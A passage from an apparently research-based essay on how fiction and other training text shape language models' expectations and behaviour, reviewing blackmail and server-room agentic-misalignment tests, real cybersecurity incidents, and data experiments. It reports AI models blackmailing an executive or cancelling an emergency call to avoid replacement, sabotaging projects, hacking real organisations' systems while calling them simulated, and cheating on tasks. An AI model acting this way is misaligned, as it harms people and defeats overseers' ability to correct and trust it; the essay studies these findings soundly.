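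The size of the reversal varies between models. Li and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Conflict and surprise together made up 55% to 68% of sentences in the base versions and 33% to 39% in the post-trained versions, only slightly below the human figure of 41%. Part of the drop in OLMo may come from the difference in prompts, because the base model received only the unfinished story, whereas the post-trained versions received an instruction to continue it. The classifier measured emotion, so it could count a calm sentence about a massacre as neutral.

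Newer models' stories also have predictable endings. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model guess the ending of a story 100 times after nearly every sentence. In the last fifth of *New Yorker* stories, 61% of the guesses were still wrong. For stories by ten of the models that score highest on a creative writing test, the figure was 21.5%, lower than for amateur writers. Model-written stories may have been easier to guess because the guesser was also a language model. The result shows that these stories lack suspense, but they could still contain many disasters.

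These studies seriously weaken the claim that assistants have simply inherited the drama in their training text, but they don't show that post-training gives a model accurate expectations. An assistant may write soothing stories because the people who rated its replies preferred them, while its estimates of how often things go wrong stay the same or change independently. Cho and Koshiyama compared base and post-trained versions of eleven models and found that post-training changed the estimates, but not in a consistent direction. It raised the total of the two chances by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models.

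A model can also be too mild. The base model wrongly predicts a fight where there would have been none, but a model that has learned that setbacks are brief and everything works out could overlook a real emergency. Its calm tone would make that mistake harder for a user to notice.

### Deciding whether a warning sign is serious

The usual rule for judging a warning sign is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is

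odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (how often the sign appears in real cases / how often it appears in false alarms)

Suppose in the invented town, a page goes missing from the accounts in 50% of the disputes that involve theft and 1% of those that don't. The ratio in brackets is then 50. The table shows what happens if a model gets this ratio or the rate of theft wrong.

| | Rate of theft | Ratio | Chance of theft after a page goes missing |
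|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| Rate taken from the town's writing | 30% | 50 | 96% |
| Ratio taken from crime novels | 0.1% | 500 | 33% |
| Ratio taken from reassuring stories | 0.1% | 5 | 0.5% |

A correct base rate is not enough for a model to judge a particular case well. A model can estimate accurately how rare theft is and still greatly overestimate the chance that a missing page was stolen, if it learned about missing pages from novels, where they often point to theft.

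The assistant's best action also depends on the costs. If a theft would cost $100,000, and a $200 search for the page would prevent that loss, the search is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 0.2%. If a false accusation would do $40,000 of damage and a correct one would save the whole $100,000, accusing the partner makes sense only above about 29%. At the correct 5%, the assistant should look for the page and accuse nobody. The ratio from crime novels would lead it to accuse the partner, while the reassuring ratio would still barely justify a search. Cheap, reversible checks are useful partly because they make sense across a wide range of wrong estimates.

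In the closest real test, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) asked two models whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. English-language media covered the 22 countries in the test very unequally, publishing about 0.3 articles for each violent event or protest in Myanmar and 64 for each one in Israel. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, though it happened in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from the four most-covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

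Llama's training data may have mentioned countries such as Somalia mainly in reports of violence, which would explain why the model always predicted more of it. But GPT-4o's failures show that heavy coverage doesn't always lead a model to predict the worst. A simple statistical formula that used figures on recent violence, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either model. That comparison was unfair at first because the models had received only the country's name and the dates, but when Nemkova added three months of event counts, both models' overall scores got worse. They improved only for the most-covered countries, where GPT-4o now correctly predicted three of the five escalations.

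Both models are well behind today's best, but newer ones can also adjust poorly to evidence. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether estimates rise or fall steadily as evidence for one side accumulates. In five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Looking up the facts doesn't always help either. When Hobor and colleagues let models search the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled, although GPT-5.2 seemed to improve.

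Someone who asks an assistant for the chance of theft should also ask, separately, for the chance of an innocent explanation, and distrust both answers if they add up to much more than 100%. Asking for numbers also helps. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models have learned the general pattern of how people use words such as "likely" and "unlikely", but attach slightly different probabilities to them than people do. A manager who reads that theft is "unlikely" may therefore assume a different probability from the one the assistant used for its advice.

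## Whether a dramatic situation is taken as real

An assistant told that a business partner is stealing may have to judge whether the theft, the partner and the business are real before it decides what to do. People use language models to write thrillers and to play characters in them, and developers test models with invented emergencies. Pivotal situations are common in stories and tests but rare in ordinary work, so a dramatic scene is evidence that someone made it up. A model that has learned from its training text how to behave well in such a situation could still behave badly if it judges that the scene is invented and nobody will get hurt.

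### Drama as a sign of staging

Suppose an assistant in the invented town receives a million tasks. Most are real work, some are requests for fiction or role-play, and a few are tests by its developer. In some of the million tasks, the assistant comes across emails showing that one partner will empty the firm's account tonight.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share with this scene | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
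| Real work | 980,000 | 0.01% | 98 |
| Fiction and role-play | 15,000 | 5% | 750 |
| Tests | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |

Only 98 of the 1,848 scenes are real, or 5.3%. The assistant would be right to doubt any one of them, even though 98% of its tasks are real. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the calculation is

odds that the scene is real = (real tasks / staged tasks) × (how often the scene appears in real tasks / how often it appears in staged tasks)

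The first ratio is 49. The second is 1/875, because the scene appears in 0.01% of real tasks and 8.75% of staged ones. If the second ratio stays the same, the answer depends heavily on how much of the assistant's work is real.

| Share of tasks that are real | Chance that the scene is real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 5.3% |
| 99.9% | 53% |
| 99.99% | 92% |

A popular assistant probably does far more real work than this example assumes, which would favour taking the scene seriously. But a model learns from text and from practice tasks that developers built, in which hardly anything it does affects anyone, rather than from a record of its own use. Its expectations may therefore resemble the top row of the table even though its daily work resembles the bottom one. Training data includes true accounts of crises, in news and history, but these mostly describe other people's crises after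 they ended, so an inbox with a deadline tonight looks more like the opening of a story than like one of those accounts.

Often the best action is the same whether the scene is real or staged. Suppose that treating a real scene as staged would do $1 million of damage, and treating a staged scene as real would waste $100 of effort. Care is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the scene is real exceeds 0.01%, which it does in every row. As with the missing page, this justifies checks that take little effort, but not accusations.

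### The blackmail test

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models into a similar scene, but one in which the model itself could do wrong. Fortune (2025) described the first version in May. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

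A larger study followed in June and tested 16 models from several developers. The researchers used the term *agentic misalignment* for the behaviour, in which a model working as an agent harms its organisation to avoid being replaced or to achieve its goals. They also tested a more extreme scene, in which the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the results from 100 runs per model in each scene.

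| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the call for help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

GPT-4.5 cancelled the call in only 7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. For the server-room scene, the researchers excluded any model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of runs when the scenario gave it no motive to let the executive die, so accidental cancellations can't explain the high rates.

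When researchers asked Claude to consider whether the scene was real, it went on to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scene was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scene was an evaluation. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, gave these figures in a thread that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. If models blackmailed people because they took the scene for fiction, the rate would have been higher when Claude concluded that it was an evaluation.

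Lynch suggested that models behave worse when they think nobody is watching. That may be right, but the researchers didn't randomly assign whether Claude believed the scene was real. Claude judged that itself in each run, and whatever led it to call a scene real may also have led it to blackmail. If Claude was already following the plot of a thriller, it could easily have done both, since characters in thrillers rarely suspect that their situation is fictional. Telling Claude at random that the scene was real or staged would have been a better test.

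Asking Claude to consider whether the scene was real may also have changed its behaviour. The blackmail rate was 96% in the main test, but here the overall rate can't have been higher than 55%, no matter how many runs reached each conclusion. If the rest of the set-up was the same, the question reduced blackmail by at least 41 percentage points.

### The gun on the wall

The playwright Anton Chekhov advised writers not to hang a gun on the wall in the first act unless someone fires it later. The researchers acknowledged that their scene might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, because they had put so many important facts side by side that a model might naturally tend to use them all. In a real inbox, an email about an affair would probably sit among thousands about invoices and parking.

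Lynch's thread describes how the team deliberately built the plot to push the model towards seeing harm as its only option. They made the chief executive unreachable, had employees try and fail to change the decision, and set an imminent deadline. These details are more typical of a script than of an office. By the reasoning above, the changes that made blackmail more likely also made the scene easier to recognise as invented.

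The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist called the work "deeply, offensively unserious" and rewrote the scene so that the staff behaved professionally and the replacement was a routine switch to another company's model. In the new version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the switch without resistance in just about half. In others it leaked the affair or invented technical objections. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result because the new scene was more plausible.

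The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, had told Claude to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted this instruction from one of the rewritten versions, the self-preservation disappeared in all ten runs. In the original scene, the blackmail persisted without the instruction, as Lynch had also reported. Perhaps the original plot, unlike the more realistic one, was strong enough to produce the behavior without that hint.

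In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes, better controls and clearer theories. They don't dismiss the danger, and think it reasonable to assume that models can copy the human schemes in their training data.

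Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered nostalgebraist. He accepted that the scenes were unrealistic and that the model was probably continuing the text in the direction it seemed to be heading. But he argued that because Anthropic had trained Claude not to do such things even in contrived scenes, one clear case was enough to show that the training had failed. This is a good reply, because if a model with a real email account mistakes an unlucky week at a real company for a fictional plot, the threat it sends will still reach a real person.

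Lynch was most surprised that prompts tuned on one Claude model also worked, unchanged, on models from other companies. Mowshowitz put a lot of weight on this finding because it made it much less likely that the behavior was a quirk. But the finding doesn't count against the explanation from plots. The companies' models were probably trained on many of the same stories, so a scene that leads one model to blackmail should lead the others to it too.

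The exercise was also meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people", a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus (reprinted in Willison, 2026). That aim favours dramatic events, as a newspaper's front page does, though it doesn't make the results false. Lynch's team went through hundreds of prompts to find ones that produced blackmail. The 96% figure therefore measures how often the finished scenario produced blackmail, not how often models blackmail people in real use. Anthropic knew of no such case when the study came out.

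Newer models may have read about the test, which got a lot of press. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenes, which it attributes partly to changes in training. But a model that recognises the scene could refuse to blackmail anyone in it and still do something similar elsewhere, much as models solve a famous riddle but fail an altered version. Lynch and colleagues therefore built new scenes and chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't say it suspected a test.

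In one of the new scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a project it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that the scene might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These are too few runs to show a difference.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

A model that mistakes a real situation for a staged one can do direct harm. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and later found a fourth. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a practice computer. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

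Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. The company revised this view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed, and concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards continuing.

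The main evidence comes from comparing how a model described material during an incident with how fresh copies of it judged the same material. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly described what it saw as real in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic showed each output separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In another incident, an unreleased research model debated for some time whether the internet was real. Its reasoning described 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy shown the same evidence one piece at a time judged 66% of it that way.

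Part of this gap is legitimate. The testers had told the model in the exercise that it was offline, which is evidence, and the fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context. Anthropic also compared answers to a direct question with the model's unprompted remarks, and Mythos 5 did not address the question in 27% of its steps. But in another 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

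It wasn't unreasonable for Mythos 5 to start by assuming the exercise was simulated, since almost every such exercise is. Its mistake was to explain away the later clues more or less one at a time, instead of considering them together. It even took the activity of real security companies for scripted parts of the exercise. Suppose the chance of a connection to the real internet was 1 in 1,000 at the start, and each clue was three times as likely there as in a replica. If the clues were independent, seven of them would raise the chance to about 69%. A model that explains away each clue before looking at the next stays at 1 in 1,000.

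Mythos 5's stated belief about whether a system was real also had surprisingly little influence on what it did. Anthropic reran one decision with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way, so its claim to be in a simulation seems to have been more of an excuse than a reason. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from going ahead, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

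The research model, by contrast, stopped by itself when it recognised the name of a real company, though in reruns from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said it was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

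These results seem to contradict the blackmail test, in which Claude behaved better when it thought the scene was staged. The effect may depend on what the model thinks the staging is for, in which case knowing only that it suspects staging isn't enough to predict whether it will behave better or worse. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to treat the targets as fake.

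Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. It found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Many of these episodes involved flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. This suggests that artificial practice, as well as fiction, can teach a model to dismiss real situations as unreal, and the incidents are weak evidence that novels caused the bias.

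In a staged version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Researchers want to know whether a model mistakes reality for a simulation, but they can hardly avoid testing this in a simulation, where the model is right to conclude that it is in one.

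### People in real and imagined dilemmas

People's behaviour also changes when they believe the stakes are real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave participants £20 and 20 chances to spend some of it on weakening a painful electric shock to another volunteer. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, and a random draw could multiply it by up to ten. The 26 people who only imagined this choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the 20 who faced it kept £12.52. In a separate survey, 74% of people predicted that participants would do less harm when the stakes were real.

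FeldmanHall and colleagues then added detail to the imagined version in stages, and people kept more money at each stage. In the most detailed version, 15 participants met the other volunteer and felt a sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as people in the real version. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a detailed enough hypothetical can reveal behaviour that a short written one does not.

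In another experiment, real stakes made people more willing to limit the total harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students had 20 seconds to decide whether to redirect a painful shock from a cage of five mice to a cage with one. Among students who imagined the situation, 34% left the shock on the five mice, compared with 16% of those who faced it. Answers to ten written dilemmas didn't predict what students did in the laboratory, but they did predict how uncomfortable the students felt.

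The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on what the real situation adds, such as money in hand or animals in view. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite their earlier work, in which the harm was lost meals and the difference went the other way. A larger study has also weakened the finding that written answers do not predict real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided which people would receive real shocks, and their earlier answers moderately predicted their choices. Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the link "very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. About a third of participants also changed their decision when they faced the same choice again, mostly to spread the pain more evenly.

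The "real" conditions in the two older experiments were also partly staged. FeldmanHall's participants watched recordings, and Bostyn's mice never received a shock. Bostyn's students were on average 55% certain that no shock would come, but most still felt very uncomfortable, and taking their doubts into account didn't change the results. People can apparently suspect that a scene is staged and still act as though it might be real. We would want roughly the same behavior from a model.

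### What conduct in a staged crisis can show

Someone who imagines giving up £20 doesn't give up anything, but a model that sends a threat in a test produces the same text as it would in a real office. If a staged scene gave the model exactly the same input as a real one, it would respond with the same probabilities. Any difference between how it acts in tests and in real use must therefore come from differences in the input, which researchers can try to find and remove.

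Until they do, bad conduct in a staged crisis is more informative than good conduct. One clear case of blackmail shows that a model is capable of it and that its training didn't reliably prevent it. Good conduct could mean that the model is trustworthy, that it noticed the test, or that the researchers ran too few trials to catch misbehavior. Lynch and colleagues ran each scene 20 times per model, and by their method of calculating uncertainty, a model that never misbehaved in those runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to 16%.

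A rate measured in a staged scene also doesn't carry over directly to real use, because how often a model does harm depends partly on how often the situation comes up. If a real inbox resembled the one in the blackmail test once in ten million tasks, a model that blackmailed 96% of the time would send about one threat per ten million tasks. Nobody knows how often such inboxes actually occur. Comparisons within one scene, such as the server-room test with and without a motive, are more reliable because the artificial details are the same in both versions.

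Staged crises can also leave out the undramatic outcome. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the blackmail researchers as writing that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers more nuanced alternatives. Anthropic's reruns of the 2026 incidents show how much an alternative can matter. The company told its research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four steps in every rerun that began when it lost its original target, but within ten steps in only 40% of those that began later, after it had started debating whether the internet was real.

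## Whether changing what a model reads changes what it does

A staged crisis can show that a model blackmails people, but not whether it learned to do so from its training text. To find out, researchers have to change the training text, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. Several groups have done this, mostly with text that other models wrote for the purpose, so their results are better evidence of how training text can change a model's behavior than of how ordinary writing has already changed it.

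### Three routes from description to conduct

A description can affect a model's behavior just by teaching it what usually happens. If most of the AI systems in its training text resist being switched off, a model asked to produce an AI system's next action will tend to produce resistance. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Training text can also change the assistant's character. *The persona selection model* reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The paper suggests that the training made a malicious character more likely, because someone who cheats is probably malicious in other ways. When the instructions explicitly asked for cheating, cheating no longer implied malice, and Claude stopped expressing a desire for world domination.

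A text can also teach reasons. An account of an official who refuses a bribe may explain that people would stop trusting the office if he took it. The same reason counts against selling exam answers, which the account never mentions.

Expectation and character correspond to different parts of one formula:

P(act | scene) = Σ P(character | scene) × P(act | character, scene)

Suppose an assistant in the invented town could win a dispute by threatening a business partner. It has a 30% chance of playing a ruthless character and a 70% chance of playing a conscientious one. The ruthless character makes the threat 80% of the time and the conscientious one 5%, so the chance of a threat is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. If the model reads text that cuts the probability of the ruthless character to 10%, the chance of a threat falls to 12.5%, and the assistant probably behaves better in other scenes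 too. Reading about how assistants behave in disputes between partners would change the 80% and the 5%, but might not change how the assistant behaves in a hospital. Reading the reasons for behaving a certain way could change what a character does in any scene where those reasons apply.

These differences can be tested. If reading changes a model mainly through expectation, the effect should fade in scenes unlike the ones described. If character matters, the same conduct should transfer more from some characters than from others. If reasons matter, adding an explanation should change an account's effect even though the act stays the same. Most real texts, and many of those in the experiments, work in all three ways at once.

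### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version read ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI, which was about 9% of the total. The other two read the ordinary text plus about 1% extra text, made up of documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems acted badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. Other models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and so on.

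The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scene and two possible actions. In one scene, an AI system is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it instead of to its developers. For 2,671 of the questions, the extra documents described similar scenes, with about 2,800 documents per question in each version. The researchers held out the other 1,503 questions and wrote no documents for them.

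They then gave all four models the same post-training, first on more than two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last two columns, the instructions described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Matched questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
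|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The documents about good conduct had a large effect that extended to the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But those questions came from textbooks on AI safety and covered the same general risks, such as deception and seeking power. The documents also explained why the AI system avoided the bad option, and often described the system considering that option first. Because the documents supplied reasons as well as examples, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

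The documents about bad conduct seem to have done little to the base model. The model trained on them scored 51% on the matched questions, compared with 45% for the model trained on unchanged text, and scored no higher on the others. Both scores on the matched questions are close to the 50% that random guessing would produce. Always picking the first option would also produce 50%, because each question appeared in both orders, and the model trained on unchanged text had the strongest bias of this kind. A score of 51% therefore indicates almost no preference, rather than a preference for harm.

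Timing also matters. When Tice and colleagues added the bad-conduct documents only near the end of the base model's training, the model chose the misaligned action in 67% to 74% of matched questions and 60% to 68% of held-out ones, well above chance. They used only a tenth as many tokens from these documents as before. After post-training, the rates fell to about 42% and 38%, still higher than for the model that had read unchanged text. So the finding that the effect of bad examples doesn't spread to new questions holds only when the examples are scattered throughout training.

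After post-training, the model that had read scattered documents about bad conduct from the start made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This result doesn't fit the hopeful or the worrying argument very well, because the same kind of document made the final assistant better or worse depending on when the model read it.

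These results have other limits. Picking one of two options is much easier than handling a crisis over many steps, which models this small can't do. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, so they don't know how much the rates would vary if they trained the same model again. Other kinds of training can also produce a low score. With the same instructions, the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size, made misaligned choices on 8% and 13% of the matched questions.

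Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories. For one, they rewrote out-of-copyright fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a loyal AI companion. For the other, they made stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets did much worse than the main documents, even though the rewritten fiction alone contained 881 million tokens, more than the main documents added at that stage. The researchers suggest that much of a story's text describes scenery and other characters, that these stories resembled the test less, and that a small model may not be able to apply low-stakes examples to high-stakes scenes. If they are right, the number of pages about an event is a poor measure of how much those pages teach a model about how to behave.

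### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) suggests that Claude blackmailed an executive in the company's test because it took the prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI system in such a story. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which gave it little guidance for working alone with access to email.

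In one experiment, researchers changed the AI system's name in a scene about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, and much more often when it was given a randomly chosen name. This fits the idea that post-training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, and that another name weakened the connection. The result doesn't show that the bad conduct came from science fiction.

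The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which AI systems follow Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After a short round of ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one that had not been trained on the stories. With a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

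Fourteen million tokens is a small amount of text, less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus. But the model was trained on the stories after pretraining, shortly before chat training. Tice and colleagues also found that extra documents had their largest effect on base models at this stage. The same number of tokens scattered through pretraining might have had much less effect.

Another set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling criticism of themselves and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many were about ordinary conversations with users. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories resemble the quiet outcomes that writers usually leave out, and the result suggests such outcomes can be useful even when they have little in common with the crisis. The researchers weren't sure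 what made the stories work, and thought any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have been enough.

In the main comparison, the control model read no additional stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the good conduct in the stories and how much from the extra training on narrative. Stories of the same length about unremarkable AI systems would have been a better control. It is also unclear why fiction worked here and not for Tice and colleagues. The models here were more capable, and the stories described how the characters made their decisions, and either difference could be responsible.

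*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) links a model's words to fiction more directly, by estimating which training passages contributed most to particular replies. When asked whether it consented to being shut down, a 52-billion-parameter model refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the most influential passages was a scene in which Hal, the spaceship computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novels, talks about enjoying work with human beings while a crew member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch. According to *Story Imprinting*, another described a person struggling to survive in the desert, so writing about people may have contributed too. These are mathematical estimates, though, and the link to Hal could come partly from the shared phrase "I enjoy".

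### The same refusal with and without reasons

To test more directly whether reasons matter, Anthropic's researchers also wrote thousands of scenes like the ones in its evaluations, each offering the assistant an unethical way to achieve its goal. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did not take that option. Average misbehaviour across three evaluations fell only from 22% to 15%.

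They then generated new replies by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the replies. Claude still refused in every transcript, but more often explained its refusal in terms of ethics and values. Training on the best set of these replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

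The difference strongly suggests that the explanations helped. If models learned only what an assistant usually does, 10,000 refusals in very similar scenes should have worked about as well with or without reasons. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies or how firmly they refused. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when every set had 8,000 transcripts.

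In an even smaller set of examples, a user asked for advice about a dilemma, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer but did not have to make the decision itself. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. The effect depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

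This gives some support to the idea that a model can learn how to act in its own crisis from reading about someone else's. But the model learned from advice written in its own voice, which is quite different from a history of a coup. Training on scenes like those in the blackmail test had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost stopped blackmailing, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

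In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added reasons to the pretraining data itself. They selected every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of the documents. Another model then inserted a short first-person comment into each document, responding to the preceding passage and based on a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the text.

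Minder and colleagues found that adding comments throughout pretraining lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary text, although none of the comments targeted these dilemmas. A smaller model with less training improved by only about two points. Adding the same comments only at the end of pretraining produced no improvement. Tice and colleagues, however, got good results from documents added late, even on held-out questions. Those questions came from the same field as the documents, while Minder and colleagues' comments responded to all sorts of web pages. Adding material late may be enough for familiar kinds of scene, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

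The comments also had to belong to the right character. Third-person comments did little to help the smaller model follow the constitution. The larger model improved on moral dilemmas only if post-training used replies in the same reflective voice. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because post-training has to connect the assistant to the character in the pretraining data. The effect therefore came from reasons and character together, and ordinary books won't necessarily match the post-training replies in this way.

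### Traits from human characters

Most writing about crises is about people, so documents about AI systems leave open whether reading about people also changes what a model does. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tests this with stories that have only human characters. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives good advice until insulted, then gives subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The researchers then had another model chat with the trained model about unrelated problems.

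After an insult, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, but it never did so when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice after an insult in 0.9% of conversations. In one example, a user was rude about advice on a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, and the assistant recommended bypassing the breaker. The training stories never featured an AI system, but the assistant still learned from them when to turn against someone.

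Copying phrases can't fully explain such results. In another experiment, characters gave correct advice about spreadsheets and never said whether they liked the work, but the narration hinted at it through their body language. Kimi K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after reading about characters who enjoyed spreadsheets, 16% after reading about characters who disliked them, and 43% after reading neutral narration. Its preferences for related tasks, such as logic puzzles, also shifted.

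The assistant picked up habits more often from characters who resembled it. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people and dismissive people, and gave each type a different odd habit, such as mentioning bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the contrasting characters were instead polite people asking for help, the gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20%. When instructed to act dismissively, the assistant favored the dismissive characters' habit, so the model had learned both habits and used the one that fitted its current character.

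In preliminary experiments, habits did not transfer to the assistant much better from stories about AI systems than from stories about people. Some less obvious features did matter. When the stories were otherwise alike, the assistant adopted habits from people with links to universities such as Yale about 50% of the time, compared with 22% for people from less prestigious universities.

This suggests that in writing about coups, the general who seizes power may influence an assistant less than his polite, well-educated adviser does. Crises involve many people like the adviser, including lawyers, doctors, civil servants and aides. If an adviser in a novel responds to humiliation by quietly ruining the general's plans, that may be a worse example for an assistant than the coup itself. The experiments didn't test political stories, but they do show that a character's usual helpfulness doesn't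 stop a model from learning what the character does when provoked.

These results complicate the character route. Mentioning bees isn't part of any recognisable personality, so training attached a new habit to a type of person rather than only selecting a complete person the model had already learned. *Story Imprinting* proposes that when patterns in the model's internal states are similar enough between a story and a conversation, the model applies what it learned in one to the other.

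The stories were also unlike real fiction. They were 500 to 1,000 words long, had no clear plot and together repeated the same trait hundreds or thousands of times. Some simple habits survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a base model on a mixture closer to pretraining data, the preference for similar characters transferred much more weakly.

### First-person reactions

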